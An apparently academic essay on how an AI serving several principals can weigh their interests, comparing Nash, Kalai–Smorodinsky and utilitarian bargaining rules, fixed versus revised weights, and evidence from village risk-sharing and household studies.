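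One test used past Lending Club loans. The system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the stakeholders were the bank, the applicant and a regulator. The other test used data on home visits to infants, with a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent as the stakeholders. In the lending test, systems that only predicted outcomes were more accurate, but the compromise rules did better on fairness measures and recommended a wider variety of actions. Better predictions or more training data improved accuracy and profit but did not clearly change how the compromise rules performed.

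Each application is a new bargain, so the implied weights of the bank and the applicant can differ from one loan to the next. The system chooses one of only three actions, without lotteries, so the KS rule usually can't give both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gains.

Vineis and colleagues let the choice of rule depend on the use. The user chooses several measures of performance and a weight for each, and the system selects the rule with the highest weighted score. It rescales each measure so that the worst rule in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. As with relative utilitarianism, adding a bad option can therefore change the result. Suppose Nash has an accuracy of 0.80 and a fairness score of 0.70, KS has 0.76 and 0.78, and the user gives accuracy a weight of 60 per cent. Nash wins by 0.60 to 0.40. If the user adds a third rule with an accuracy of 0.40 and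 a fairness score of 0.70, KS wins by 0.94 to 0.60.

The stakeholders' values in both tests came from simple assumptions plus random noise, not from the stated preferences of real banks, borrowers or parents. The conflict between performance and fairness became sharper when Vineis and colleagues made the bank and the applicant more self-interested, so the results depend on these assumptions. They also assume that stakeholders report their values honestly, and leave strategic reporting to future work.

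A small example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a full loan is worth 0.4 to the bank and 0.9 to the applicant, a smaller loan 0.5 and 0.6, and a refusal 0.3 and 0.1, with fallbacks of zero for both. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both grant the full loan. If the bank claims the full loan is worth only 0.3 to it, both rules grant the smaller loan, which the bank prefers.

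## One bargain over all decisions compared with a new bargain for each

An AI could strike one bargain over all the decisions it expects to make and use the resulting weights in each, instead of bargaining separately over each one as the lending system does. The two approaches can give different outcomes even with the same principals, preferences and bargaining rule.

### Why an efficient plan has one weight ratio

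Suppose that each principal's total utility is the sum of what it gets from each decision, and that no choice in one decision limits the options in another. If the first decision gives the principals u₁ and u₂ and the second gives them v₁ and v₂, the weighted total of a plan is

w₁(u₁ + v₁) + w₂(u₂ + v₂) = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂) + (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂).

Each bracket on the right depends on only one decision, so a plan maximises the total exactly when it maximises each bracket. Every efficient plan maximises some weighted total, so each decision in it must maximise its own bracket under the same weights.

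Separate bargains usually break this condition. In the earlier example with two resources, principal 1 values all the computing time at 3 and all the staff time at 1, and principal 2 values them at 2 and 1. If the AI bargains over each resource alone, both frontiers are straight lines, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solutions both give each principal half of each resource. Principal 1's total is then 2 and principal 2's is 1.5. Principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's is two thirds for computing time and 1 for staff time, so the AI has missed a trade that would help principal 2 without hurting principal 1. Principal 1 could give up staff time worth 0.2 to each of them and take computing time worth 0.2 to itself, and principal 2 would lose only about 0.13 from giving up that computing time.

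A single Nash bargain over both resources gives totals of 2.25 and 1.5, and a single KS bargain gives 2.12 and 1.59. Neither principal loses from combining these decisions under either rule, but in other cases one can. Suppose the AI divides the budget from the running example and then a second budget that both principals value linearly, with each full budget worth 1 to each of them. Separate Nash bargains give totals of 1.167 and 1.077, while one Nash bargain over both gives 1.125 each, so principal 1 would prefer separate bargains. Separate bargains waste very little here because the weight ratios, 0.866 and 1, are close. If the AI used the separate outcomes as the fallback for a joint bargain, each principal would gain only 0.003.

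The argument also requires utilities to add up across decisions. If the weights were equal and principal 2's utility were the square root of the total money it received from two equal budgets, the AI should give it a quarter of one budget in total. An AI that treated each budget as principal 2's only income would give it a quarter of each. One weight ratio would still apply to the whole plan, but the AI would have to track what each principal had already received.

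### Two choices, or one

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much value separate bargains can waste. In their example, Jenny divides her belief equally between a utilitarian moral theory and a common-sense one. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. The table gives the value of each combination, first to the utilitarian theory and then to the common-sense theory.

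| | Extinction risk | Homeless support |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one | (10, −10) | (−9, −9) |
| Let two die | (9, 9) | (−10, 10) |

The utilitarian theory gives killing one a 1-unit advantage and reducing extinction risk a 19-unit advantage. The common-sense theory gives helping homeless people a 1-unit advantage and not killing a 19-unit advantage.

When there are only two options and each theory's fallback is the option it ranks lower, the Nash solution picks each option with a probability equal to the belief in the theory that prefers it. If the probability of the first option is q and the belief in its theory is p, the Nash product is proportional to qᵖ(1−q)¹⁻ᵖ, which is largest at q = p. Jenny, whose belief is split evenly between the two theories, should therefore toss a fair coin for each choice. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of one quarter, and the average value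 is 0 for each theory. Both theories assign −9 to one of these combinations, in which she kills somebody and gives the money to the cause that the utilitarian theory ranks far lower.

If Jenny makes one bargain over both choices, with a fallback of (−10, −10), the Nash and KS solutions are both (9, 9). Each theory gains 19 over the fallback, so their Nash weights are equal. If Jenny keeps these weights fixed and makes one choice at a time, she reaches the same point. She lets two die because 9.5 − 0.5 is more than 0.5 − 9.5, and she gives the money to extinction risk for the same reason.

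The separate coin tosses imply that the utilitarian theory has 19 times the weight of the common-sense theory in the first choice and a nineteenth of its weight in the second. Using any single ratio between these extremes for both choices gives (9, 9), so a joint Nash bargain selects this outcome whenever Jenny's belief in the utilitarian theory is between 5 and 95 per cent. At 90 per cent, separate bargains give an average of (8, −8), which is worse for both theories.

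The difference arises because, in a bargain over a single pair of options, a rule that ignores units treats a theory's preference of 1 unit the same as a preference of 19. Each preference spans the whole range from the fallback to the ideal. When one bargain covers both choices, the relative strength of the theory's two preferences can affect the outcome.

### How large should the bargain be?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash approach. Nobody can include every decision of a lifetime in one bargain, so people must divide the problem into parts, and no single division is the correct one. They argue that a usable theory's recommendations should be much the same under a wide range of divisions. The Nash approach doesn't meet this condition, which is one reason they tentatively prefer to maximise expected moral value, with degrees of belief as weights.

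They say their preferred approach has no direct counterpart to the problem, provided the theories agree that the choices are separable. This is right if the units of value stay fixed. If Jenny rescaled each theory's values to run from 0 to 1 within each choice, as relative utilitarianism does, both choices would be ties and she might as well toss coins again. The advantage comes more from keeping the units and weights fixed across choices than from adding values instead of multiplying them.

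In a reply, Diffractor uses the same fact to defend bargaining. Two people who share a home can bargain once over the whole relationship, which gives each of them a weight. They can then maximise the weighted sum in every smaller decision without bargaining again. If one cares most about furniture and the other about food, each usually gets their way on what matters most to them.

Both principals can do better under one bargain over all decisions than under separate bargains, even if the weights are somewhat wrong. Suppose an AI makes 99 decisions and must serve one of two principals in each. In decision k, being served is worth k/100 to principal 1 or 1 − k/100 to principal 2. Separate bargains toss a coin each time, so each principal expects a total of 24.75. One bargain over all the decisions gives the principals equal weights, so the AI serves principal 1 in decisions above number 50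 and principal 2 in those below it, and tosses a coin for number 50. Each principal then expects 37. If the AI sets principal 1's weight 10 per cent too high, principal 1 gets 38.2 and principal 2 gets 35.7. Principal 1's weight would have to be about 2.3 times its correct value before principal 2 did worse than with coin tosses.

Rough weights can be good enough when there are many decisions and the principals care about them to different degrees. They are much less safe when a few large decisions dominate. In the example with computing time and staff time, the correct weight ratio is two thirds. At a ratio of 0.7, principal 1 gets all the computing time, and at 0.65 principal 2 gets everything.

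It is also hard to say which decisions belong in the bargain. Suppose an AI can do a task that is worth 3 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, with no conflict between them, and must also divide a budget that both value linearly and that is worth 1 in total. If the AI bargains over the budget alone, each principal gets half. If it includes the task, the Nash solution gives the whole budget to principal 2, because principal 1 has already gained so much from the task, and the KS solution gives principal 2 two thirds. All these divisions are efficient, so efficiency is no guide to whether the task should be included. Whoever chooses which decisions to include can therefore favour a principal, much as a designer can by choosing the fallback.

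An agent with repetitive work, such as sharing a computing cluster among the same teams every week, could probably state a useful approximation of the large problem. It would need to estimate how often each kind of decision arises, how much each principal gains from it, and what each principal would have without the AI over the whole period. An assistant with open-ended duties would have to guess at all of these, and its principals could dispute any of the guesses.

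### Before or after the uncertainty ends

The same question arises when the AI will face only one decision but doesn't yet know which. It can apply its rule now, to plans that specify an action for each case, or wait and apply the rule to the case that occurs.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the AI gets the task or the budget from the last example. If the AI waits for the toss before choosing, the expected utilities of principals 1 and 2 are 1.75 and 0.75 under either rule. If it settles on a plan before the toss, they are 1.5 and 1 under Nash and 1.67 and 0.83 under KS. Principal 1 therefore wants the AI to wait and principal 2 wants it to settle beforehand, even though they agree about the facts and the rule.

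Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules avoid such disputes. Let F(S) be the utilities that a rule selects from the feasible set S, and let ½S + ½T be the set of expected utilities from all plans for a fair coin toss between problems S and T. The strict condition, linearity, is

F(½S + ½T) = ½F(S) + ½F(T),

and likewise for other probabilities. The left side is the result of settling now and the right side is the expected result of waiting. Myerson proved that a linear and Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian. A weighted sum splits into one part for each case, just as it does for separate decisions, so the best plan consists of the best choice in each case. Unequal weights pass the test too, as long as they stay fixed. Myerson thus reaches, by way of timing, the fixed weights that Harsanyi derived from an observer's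 preferences.

The weaker condition, concavity, requires only that settling early give every party at least as much as waiting. Myerson proved that a concave, Pareto-optimal rule that also satisfies Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The egalitarian rule is concave because, if everyone would gain g in one case and h in the other, a plan that promises the same outcomes gives everyone the average of g and h, and the best egalitarian plan can't give less. In the coin example, each principal expects to gain 0.75 by waiting and 1 by settling early, though equalising gains leaves unused some of the gain the task could give principal 1. The Nash solution satisfies the independence axiom but is excluded because it isn't concave.

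However, utilitarian and egalitarian rules depend on the units of utility. By Myerson's first theorem, no efficient rule can be both linear and independent of those units unless it gives all the weight to one party.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a related reason to distrust the Nash solution under uncertainty. A donor is torn between a theory that favours a poverty charity and one that favours an animal charity. If value is proportional to money, the Nash solution ranks an even split of the donation no higher than a coin toss that gives one charity all of it. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the toss. The toss is also unstable, because a donor who bargained again after the coin landed would go back to the even split.

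Relative utilitarianism partly avoids the trade-off Myerson identified. Baris's *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) shows that replacing Nash's independence axiom with a weak form of linearity, while keeping the other three axioms, gives exactly this rule. Peitler interprets the central axiom as dynamic consistency, meaning that if an arbitrator plans a solution for every possible problem, the plan's expected result should be the solution of the expected problem. Baris concludes that relative utilitarianism, unlike Nash and KS, is efficient in advance when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems.

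The word "weak" matters because relative utilitarian weights keep the same ratio only if the ratio of the parties' largest possible gains stays the same. The largest gains are 3 and 2 for computing time alone, and 1 and 1 for staff time alone. Applied to each resource separately, the rule treats every division as equally good. It would allow the AI to give all the computing time to principal 2, for a gain of 2, and all the staff time to principal 1, for a gain of 1. Another division would give principal 2 an extra 0.33 without reducing principal 1's gain.

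Pivato reaches a similar conclusion from the parties' own interests. Suppose a society must choose one rule for an endless random series of bargains, and each member expects to occupy every role equally often. Under certain assumptions about which problems arise, the plain utilitarian sum gives each member the highest expected utility, and relative utilitarianism is the best of the rules that don't depend on the units of utility. In the budget example, someone equally likely to be either principal would have an expected utility of 0.625 under relative utilitarianism, 0.622 under Nash and 0.618 under KS. But an AI's principals often know their roles. If principal 2 will always be the risk-averse one, it gets 0.5 under relative utilitarianism and 0.577 under Nash, so it has no reason to accept the argument.

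### Uncertain fallbacks

A party's fallback may be uncertain even when the options are clear, as when a principal is waiting to hear about a grant. *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson 1990) is part of a line of work on this case, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite it as one of the axiomatic justifications of the Nash solution. A central axiom in this work, disagreement point concavity, requires every party to be at least as happy to settle now, on the basis of expected payoffs, as to wait until the uncertainty ends (Bossert and Peters 1999, *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*).

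On a flat frontier, settling now and waiting give the same expected result under both the Nash and KS solutions. If two principals divide $100 and principal 1's fallback is equally likely to be $0 or $40, principal 1 expects $60 by waiting to learn its fallback. It also gets $60 by settling now with the average fallback of $20. On the curved frontier of the running example, the Nash solution can fail the axiom. If principal 2's fallback is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, principal 2 prefers to wait, because it expects 0.652 by waiting and gets 0.648 by settling now. If principal 1's fallback is the uncertain one instead, neither principal loses by settling now. Principal 1 gets 0.733 either way, and principal 2's utility rises from 0.512 to 0.516.

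The Nash solution therefore satisfies only weaker conditions. For example, *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* covers the case where one possible fallback lies on the straight line from the other to the agreement, and in that case timing never matters. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, finds that a set of axioms for uncertain fallbacks leads to a family of rules that includes both the Nash and the egalitarian solutions. Axioms about uncertain fallbacks alone thus rule out fewer solutions than Myerson's theorems, in which the whole problem is uncertain.

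Bossert and Peters instead consider parties that judge an uncertain gain only by its worst case. A rule should then never leave room to raise every party's worst gain. They prove that efficient rules pass this test only if, for any two fallbacks, one of them gives every party at least as large a gain as the other does. The Nash solution fails this test. With fallbacks of (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), principals 1 and 2 gain 0.400 and 0.447 in the first case and 0.473 and 0.326 in the second. The AI could give each principal a little more of the budget in its worse case, which would raise their worst gains from 0.40 and 0.33 to 0.42 and 0.34. They also show that no rule passes the corresponding test if the parties look only at their best cases.

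### The case for one decision at a time

A separate bargain for each decision needs only that decision's options and fallbacks. It doesn't rely on forecasts, and unforeseen changes can't make its weights out of date.

Separate bargains also guarantee each principal half of their largest possible gain in every decision, whereas one large bargain guarantees it only for the total. Under one large bargain over the series of 99 decisions, principal 2 gets nothing from 49 of them. If those 49 come first and the principals then stop using the AI, principal 2 has received nothing, compared with an expected 6.1 from coin tosses. A principal who gives way today has to trust that the later decisions will arise and that the AI will still follow the plan.

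People may also misread a plan that makes up for a loss on one decision with a gain on another. Under a single Nash bargain, principal 1 gets no staff time but three quarters of the computing time. Someone who looked only at the staff time would conclude that the AI gave principal 1 less weight, although it used the same weights for both decisions.

Countries negotiating over trade and the environment face the same choice. *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points* proposes a family of rules for two linked issues that give efficient outcomes in which the parties' relative gains are equal across the issues. Unlike a single weight ratio, these rules let the parties see how fair the agreement is on each issue.

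A procedure that decides one case at a time need not split every case. Peitler notes that the American Arbitration Association says its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. Arbitrators mostly judge which side is right, and don't weigh the parties' interests as a bargaining rule does. But they can give one party everything because they apply the same standards to every case, and parties may accept a loss more easily if they expect those standards to help them in another case.

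### An AI that chooses between the two

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI should use both approaches. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. Finding those terms for every decision would take a lot of time and resources, so the paper recommends that AI systems approximate them with less demanding methods and spend more effort only when it is worthwhile.

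Levine and colleagues sort the methods by how the AI finds the agreement and by what the agreement covers. The AI can ask real people to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, or use the stored result of an earlier one. The agreement can cover a single case, a rule for many similar cases, or the weight that each party's welfare gets. With agreed weights, the AI can calculate expected utility in later cases without bargaining again. Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default, with other weights for systems that have special functions. They mention public health bodies, which negotiate such weights to distribute limited resources.

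In their formal version, the ideal agreement maximises the Nash product of the parties' gains. The AI chooses the method with the highest expected value of

(product of the gains) − (cost of the method),

where the cost includes computing and the trouble of asking people for information. This loses one advantage of the Nash solution, because the product depends on the units of utility and the cost does not. In the budget example, the AI would pay up to 0.031, the difference between the two products, to find the Nash solution instead of using an even split of the money. If principal 2 reported 100√y instead of √y, the AI would pay 100 times as much for the same improvement.

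Levine and colleagues treat direct negotiation over a specific case as closest to the ideal and stored results as less accurate. This is plausible for one isolated decision, but stored results can do better when there are many separable decisions. In the series of 99 decisions, each principal gets 24.75 if they bargain exactly over each decision and 37 if they use stored equal weights. Levine and colleagues' formula allows the agreement to be either one action or a set of rules, so it doesn't specify how much one bargain should cover.

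Negotiating over a specific case works better than applying a stored rule in a situation the rule wasn't designed for. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the affected neighbours agree to a late New Year's Eve party, enforcing the ban helps nobody, and an AI that knew about the agreement and understood the ban's purpose could allow an exception.

Their experiment tested this kind of case with 240 situations they wrote that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, and in the other half it would benefit mainly the rule-breaker. The researchers prompted four models to follow rules, to simulate a negotiation, to choose between these methods, or simply to answer.

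Following rules used little text and worked well on the easy cases but often failed on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost always right and used the most text. Letting the model choose used an amount of text between the two and was usually accurate, and it helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model. The researchers defined the correct answer as the agreement that a simulated negotiation would reach, which favours that method. They did not test stored welfare weights, and each case stood alone, so no model could give way in one case in return for a gain in another.

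## When an AI with several principals should revise its weights

Fixed weights let an AI decide many cases without renegotiating, but they can cause a principal to leave. Suppose the principals in the budget example agree on the Nash solution, which gives them utilities of 0.667 and 0.577, and the AI keeps using the weights of 0.464 and 0.536. Principal 1 later gets an outside offer that raises its fallback d₁ from 0 to 0.75. The AI's options have not changed, so the old weights still give principal 1 only 0.667. Principal 1 leaves, and principal 2 drops to its fallback of zero.

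The AI could re-derive the weights from the Nash solution with the new fallback. The weights would then be 0.634 for principal 1 and 0.366 for principal 2, giving them utilities of 0.917 and 0.289. This keeps principal 1 but halves principal 2's utility, and principal 1 would have stayed for 0.75. If the AI gives principal 1 exactly 0.75, principal 2 still gets 0.5, and the weights that select this point are equal.

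### The smallest change that keeps everyone in

Economists call this third approach limited commitment. The parties keep their agreement until one of them would do better by leaving, and then change it just enough to keep that party. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, worked out the general rule for village households that help each other through bad years without a court to enforce their promises. A household's participation constraint requires that staying, with the help it expects later, be at least as good as leaving and facing any punishment, such as the disapproval of neighbours.

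Each situation has an interval of weight ratios that keep both households in. If the ratio from the previous period lies inside the new interval, it stays the same. If it lies outside, it moves to the nearest end. In the budget example, both principals stay if the ratio w₁/w₂ is between

1/(2√(1−d₁)) and 1/(2d₂).

The original ratio is 0.866. When d₁ rises to 0.75, the lower end of the interval rises to 1, so the AI raises the ratio to 1. The table shows a series of changes in the two principals' fallbacks.

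| Fallbacks | Utilities, smallest revision | Principal 1's weight | Utilities, Nash re-derived | Principal 1's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.667 and 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.667 and 0.577 | 0.464 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.667 and 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.867 and 0.365 | 0.578 |
| 0.75 and 0 | 0.750 and 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.917 and 0.289 | 0.634 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.750 and 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 and 0.577 | 0.464 |
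| 0 and 0.6 | 0.640 and 0.600 | 0.455 | 0.342 and 0.811 | 0.381 |

In the second row, principal 1 has a better fallback but would still lose by leaving, so nothing changes. In the fourth row, the offer is gone, but principal 1 keeps the weight it gained. By the last row, principal 1 would have 64 per cent of the budget whatever its starting share. Narayana Kocherlakota studied a symmetric version of this problem in 1996 and found that what the parties can expect in the long run does not depend on where they began. Ligon and colleagues show that the starting point can have a lasting effect if the parties care enough about the future, because the intervals then overlap and the ratio eventually stops changing.

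With many households, those whose constraints do not bind all give up the same proportion of their consumption shares to keep the others in the arrangement, so the ratios between the unconstrained households' weights do not change.

Sometimes no revision works. If principal 1's fallback were 0.75 and principal 2's were 0.6, keeping both would take 75 and 36 per cent of the budget, or 111 per cent in total, so they should part. Chiappori and Mazzocco, in a survey of research on household decisions, describe the same three cases for married couples: the couple keeps its plan, raises one spouse's weight or separates. They add that the model doesn't determine the weights at the time of marriage. An AI that follows the rule also needs a bargain or a designer to set its first weights.

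### Why not give the party more?

Nash bargaining would divide the gains from keeping principal 1, while limited commitment gives all of them to principal 2. The argument for giving them all to principal 2 is based on evaluating the agreement from before anyone knew about the offer.

Suppose both principals think there is a 20 per cent chance that principal 1 will get the offer. If they plan to re-derive the Nash solution, principal 1's expected utility is 0.717 and principal 2's is 0.520. They could instead agree to give principal 1 70.8 per cent of the budget at first and raise this to 75 per cent if the offer comes. This leaves principal 1's expected utility at 0.717 and raises principal 2's to 0.532, because principal 2 is risk-averse and its share now varies less. A promise to give principal 1 71.7 per cent whatever happened would add only 0.0002 more for principal 2, and principal 1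 would break it if the offer came.

The comparison depends on principal 1 getting a higher initial share. If it instead gets 66.7 per cent at first and 75 per cent after the offer, it expects 68.3 per cent, so it would prefer the plan that re-derives the weights.

The AI has a similar reason to keep the new weights after the offer has gone. Suppose the principals divide one budget this year and an identical one next year, and principal 1 must now accept or refuse an offer worth 0.75 in each year. If the AI keeps the new weights, principal 1 gets 75 per cent in both years and principal 2's total utility is 1. If the AI plans to return to the old weights next year, it has to give 83.3 per cent to principal 1 this year, and principal 2's total utility is only 0.986. Ligon and colleagues compare the lasting change to an informal loan, in which a household that helps another now can expect something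 back later.

Giving a party exactly its fallback leaves no room for error. If the AI underestimates principal 1's offer by 0.01, principal 1 leaves and principal 2 loses 0.5. Raising principal 1's payoff from 0.75 to 0.76 lowers principal 2's by about 0.01, so the margin is worthwhile if the chance of such an error is above 2 per cent. Chiappori and Mazzocco also note that the case for the smallest change assumes that renegotiating costs nothing. If it is costly, a larger margin may save the principals from revising the agreement several times as an offer gradually rises.

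A penalty for leaving can make revision unnecessary. In the example, an exit penalty of 0.083 would keep principal 1 at its original 66.7 per cent. But a principal that joined by mistake, or that the AI treats badly, would face the same penalty.

### Do weights stay fixed in villages?

Ligon and colleagues tested the theory with six years of data on 106 households in three villages in southern India, and found that the households shared most of their risk but not all of it. If they had shared all of it under fixed weights, a household's share of village consumption would have stayed about the same in its good and bad years. But when a household's share of village income rose by one percentage point, its share of consumption rose by 0.28 points in Aurepalle, 0.12 in Shirapur and 0.13 in Kanzara.

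They then compared four models of consumption. The table gives each model's log quasi-likelihood, a measure of fit for which higher is better. In the two models with revisions, a household's weight rises when the household would otherwise leave. In one, the weights return to their earlier values whenever possible, and in the other they stay at their revised values.

| Village | No sharing | Fixed weights | Revisions that reverse | Revisions that last |
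|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | −207.0 | −95.0 | −65.1 | −64.1 |
| Shirapur | −197.7 | −76.4 | −70.2 | −63.2 |
| Kanzara | −153.5 | −30.6 | −13.2 | −6.3 |

Fixed weights explain the data far better than no sharing, and allowing revisions improves the fit further. The evidence that revisions last is weaker, because the improvement is only 1 in Aurepalle, the model with lasting revisions has an extra parameter, and Ligon and colleagues did not think their sample was large enough for a formal comparison.

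The model also cannot match both inequality and the response of consumption to income at once. When fitted to changes in consumption, it predicts a response of about 0.13 in every village, which matches Shirapur and Kanzara but is less than half the response in Aurepalle. This fit also predicts more inequality than the villages had. When fitted to the level of consumption, the model gets closer to the actual inequality but predicts almost no response to income.

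Two later papers suggest reasons to be careful about the simple model. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds that if a whole village insures itself, the model wrongly predicts that consumption responds more to income gains than to losses. The prediction matches the data if households insure each other in much smaller groups. *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs* (Dubois, Jullien and Magnac, 2008) models villagers who use formal contracts alongside informal agreements, so they can bind themselves to some promises but not others. An AI's principals may likewise have a contract that covers fees and data but not how the AI weighs their interests.

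### Do weights stay fixed in marriages?

Married couples are a closer match for two principals who share one decision-maker. Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, used household spending data from the Consumer Expenditure Survey to test whether American spouses stick to a plan for dividing their resources, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that they do. Mazzocco's early draft, *Household Intertemporal Behavior*, explains the test. Factors that affect a spouse's decision power, such as income, can influence how the couple spreads its spending over time even under fixed weights, but only in combination with the level of spending. If the weights can change, those factors also have a direct effect. The draft reports that couples' spending followed their income more closely than the standard theory allows, while single people's spending did not.

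Evidence against fixed weights doesn't show whether couples revise their weights only when somebody might leave or bargain afresh all the time. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) use past wages to distinguish the two in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*. If couples bargain afresh, only current wages should affect the weights. If they revise only when somebody might leave, an old pay rise that once increased a spouse's weight should still affect it today.

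Theloudis and colleagues used American data from 1999 to 2019 on couples in which both spouses worked. A spouse with more weight should get more leisure, so an unexpected rise in a spouse's past wage should reduce that spouse's hours now and increase the partner's. The estimates mostly had these signs, and the tests rejected both fixed weights and constant bargaining at the 0.1 per cent level. The individual effects are less certain, since a wife's past pay rise clearly affected her husband's hours, but a husband's had no statistically significant effect on his wife's. They also found large differences between couples, many of whom behaved as if their weights were fixed. The method follows couples only while they remain married, so it can't show how many marriages ended because the weights weren't revised in time.

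*Household Sharing and Commitment* measures the weights more directly. Relative wages strongly affected the wife's weight at the time of marriage. Later wage surprises had a much smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for large surprises. This fits Chiappori and Mazzocco's view that even a one-time payment worth half a year's income is unlikely to change the weights in most marriages, because it would seldom make divorce attractive.

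These studies describe what people do, not what is fair. They suggest that long-term partners can accept weights that ignore most changes in their fallbacks, which makes the smallest-revision rule a realistic option for an AI. But affection and reputation hold spouses and neighbours together, and companies or countries sharing an AI may lack these ties.

### When principals disagree about the facts

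Weights can also change because the original agreement requires it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies a machine that acts for two people with different beliefs and preferences. For its policy to be efficient, the machine has to judge each person's expected utility by that person's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has since observed, so weight shifts towards whoever predicted better.

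In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the cake when it looks red and Bob the cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from always halving it. No fixed weights can give both of them 27, but weights that start equal can do so if the robot revises them after seeing the cake. A cake that looks red changes the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour, and the robot gives her the whole cake whenever she has more than two thirds of the weight.

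The same thing happens with the budget. Suppose the AI will see a signal before it divides the money, and principal 1 thinks a high signal is 60 per cent likely while principal 2 thinks it is 40 per cent likely. A single Nash bargain over all plans starts with a weight ratio of 0.935. A high signal multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and a low one divides it by 1.5, so principal 1 gets 87 per cent of the budget after a high signal and 36 per cent after a low one. Principal 1's expected utility is 0.667, the same as without the signal, and principal 2's rises from 0.577 to 0.624.

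The AI is settling a bet here, and bargaining again after the signal would defeat the bet's purpose. Principal 1 would like to do so after a low signal, since a fresh Nash bargain would give it 67 per cent. If Principal 1 could get more than 0.357 elsewhere, it would leave, so a principal's fallback also limits how much it can bet.

If the principals share beliefs, Critch's rule gives fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The result assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But a principal who knows that another has better information would want to learn from that principal rather than bet against them. Critch lists this problem among the open questions, along with the principals' fallback options and their incentive to misstate their beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) continues the work on shifting priorities.

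### When principals are not equally patient

Effective weights can change over time even when the AI keeps maximising the same unweighted sum. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at any time for $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Each year of delay multiplies the value of a payment by 2/3 for Alice and by 1/3 for Bob. Alice would expand now, while Bob would never expand. Waiting two years and then expanding maximises the sum of their discounted payoffs.

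Expanding in a given year rather than one year later is worth $0.67 million more to Alice and $1.67 million less to Bob, as valued in that year, so the AI should expand once Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. Their weights are equal in the first year. Because Bob discounts faster, Alice's weight relative to Bob's doubles every year, to 2 in the second year and 4 in the third, when the AI expands.

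An AI that recalculated the plan every year from that year's point of view would make the weights equal again each time. It would always decide to wait two more years and never expand. The payoffs would sum to 13.5 instead of 14.1.

Shifts like this can look like renegotiation from the outside. *Consume now or later?* finds that the choices of 98.4 per cent of sampled households are consistent with stable individual preferences once household members are allowed limited differences in patience. An auditor would therefore need to know the principals' discount rates before treating a drift in an AI's weights as evidence of favouritism.

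### Weights chosen before anyone knows their position

Another view is that a party's luck should not affect its weight. The parties should use the weights they would have chosen before knowing who would be strong, who would be weak and who would get an outside offer. Caspar Oesterheld calls these updateless weights, because a party doesn't update them when it learns its own position.

If each principal had an even chance of being either party in the budget example, and everyone knew that principal 1 would get the offer worth 0.75, each would expect 0.625 on the example's scale from the smallest revision and 0.603 from re-deriving the Nash solution. Fixed weights would give an expected 0.622 if principal 1 stayed and 0.375 if it left.

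The comparison requires a common scale for the principals' utilities, as Pivato's argument about random roles did, and it depends on which positions the parties imagine they might have had. Once principal 1 knows that it has the offer, it may not care what it would have agreed to beforehand. Updateless weights therefore need either principals who will honour them or some means of enforcement. Limited commitment is a compromise that follows the original plan as closely as it can without giving any party a reason to leave.

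Updateless weights can change over time. The bets in Critch's model are updateless because the principals choose in advance how the weights will respond to each observation. It is less clear whether a party that sets aside its position should also set aside its beliefs. If it does, the principals no longer have different beliefs to bet on.

### Five designs compared

A designer could set the weights directly or derive them from a single bargain and then keep them fixed. The AI could instead re-derive them at every decision, revise them only when a principal would otherwise leave, or revise them at set dates.

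| Design | Weight ratio across decisions | When threats and lies pay | Will principals stay? | New principals | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by decree | One | Before the designer decides | Not if fallbacks rise | Designer chooses a weight | Easy |
| One bargain, then fixed | One | During the bargain | Not if fallbacks rise | Need a new bargain | Easy after the bargain |
| Re-derived every time | Keeps changing | Always | Yes, if an agreement exists | Included automatically | Hard |
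| Revised when someone would leave | One between revisions | When a principal claims a better offer | Yes, if an agreement exists | Need a separate rule | Needs a record of revisions |
| Revised at set dates | One between dates | Before each date | Not always between dates | Wait for the next date | Easy between dates |

Using a single weight ratio for all decisions avoids the trades missed when each decision is bargained over separately. Revising the weights when a principal would otherwise leave loses some of this efficiency, but less than the principal's departure would. Fixed weights are efficient only while every principal stays.

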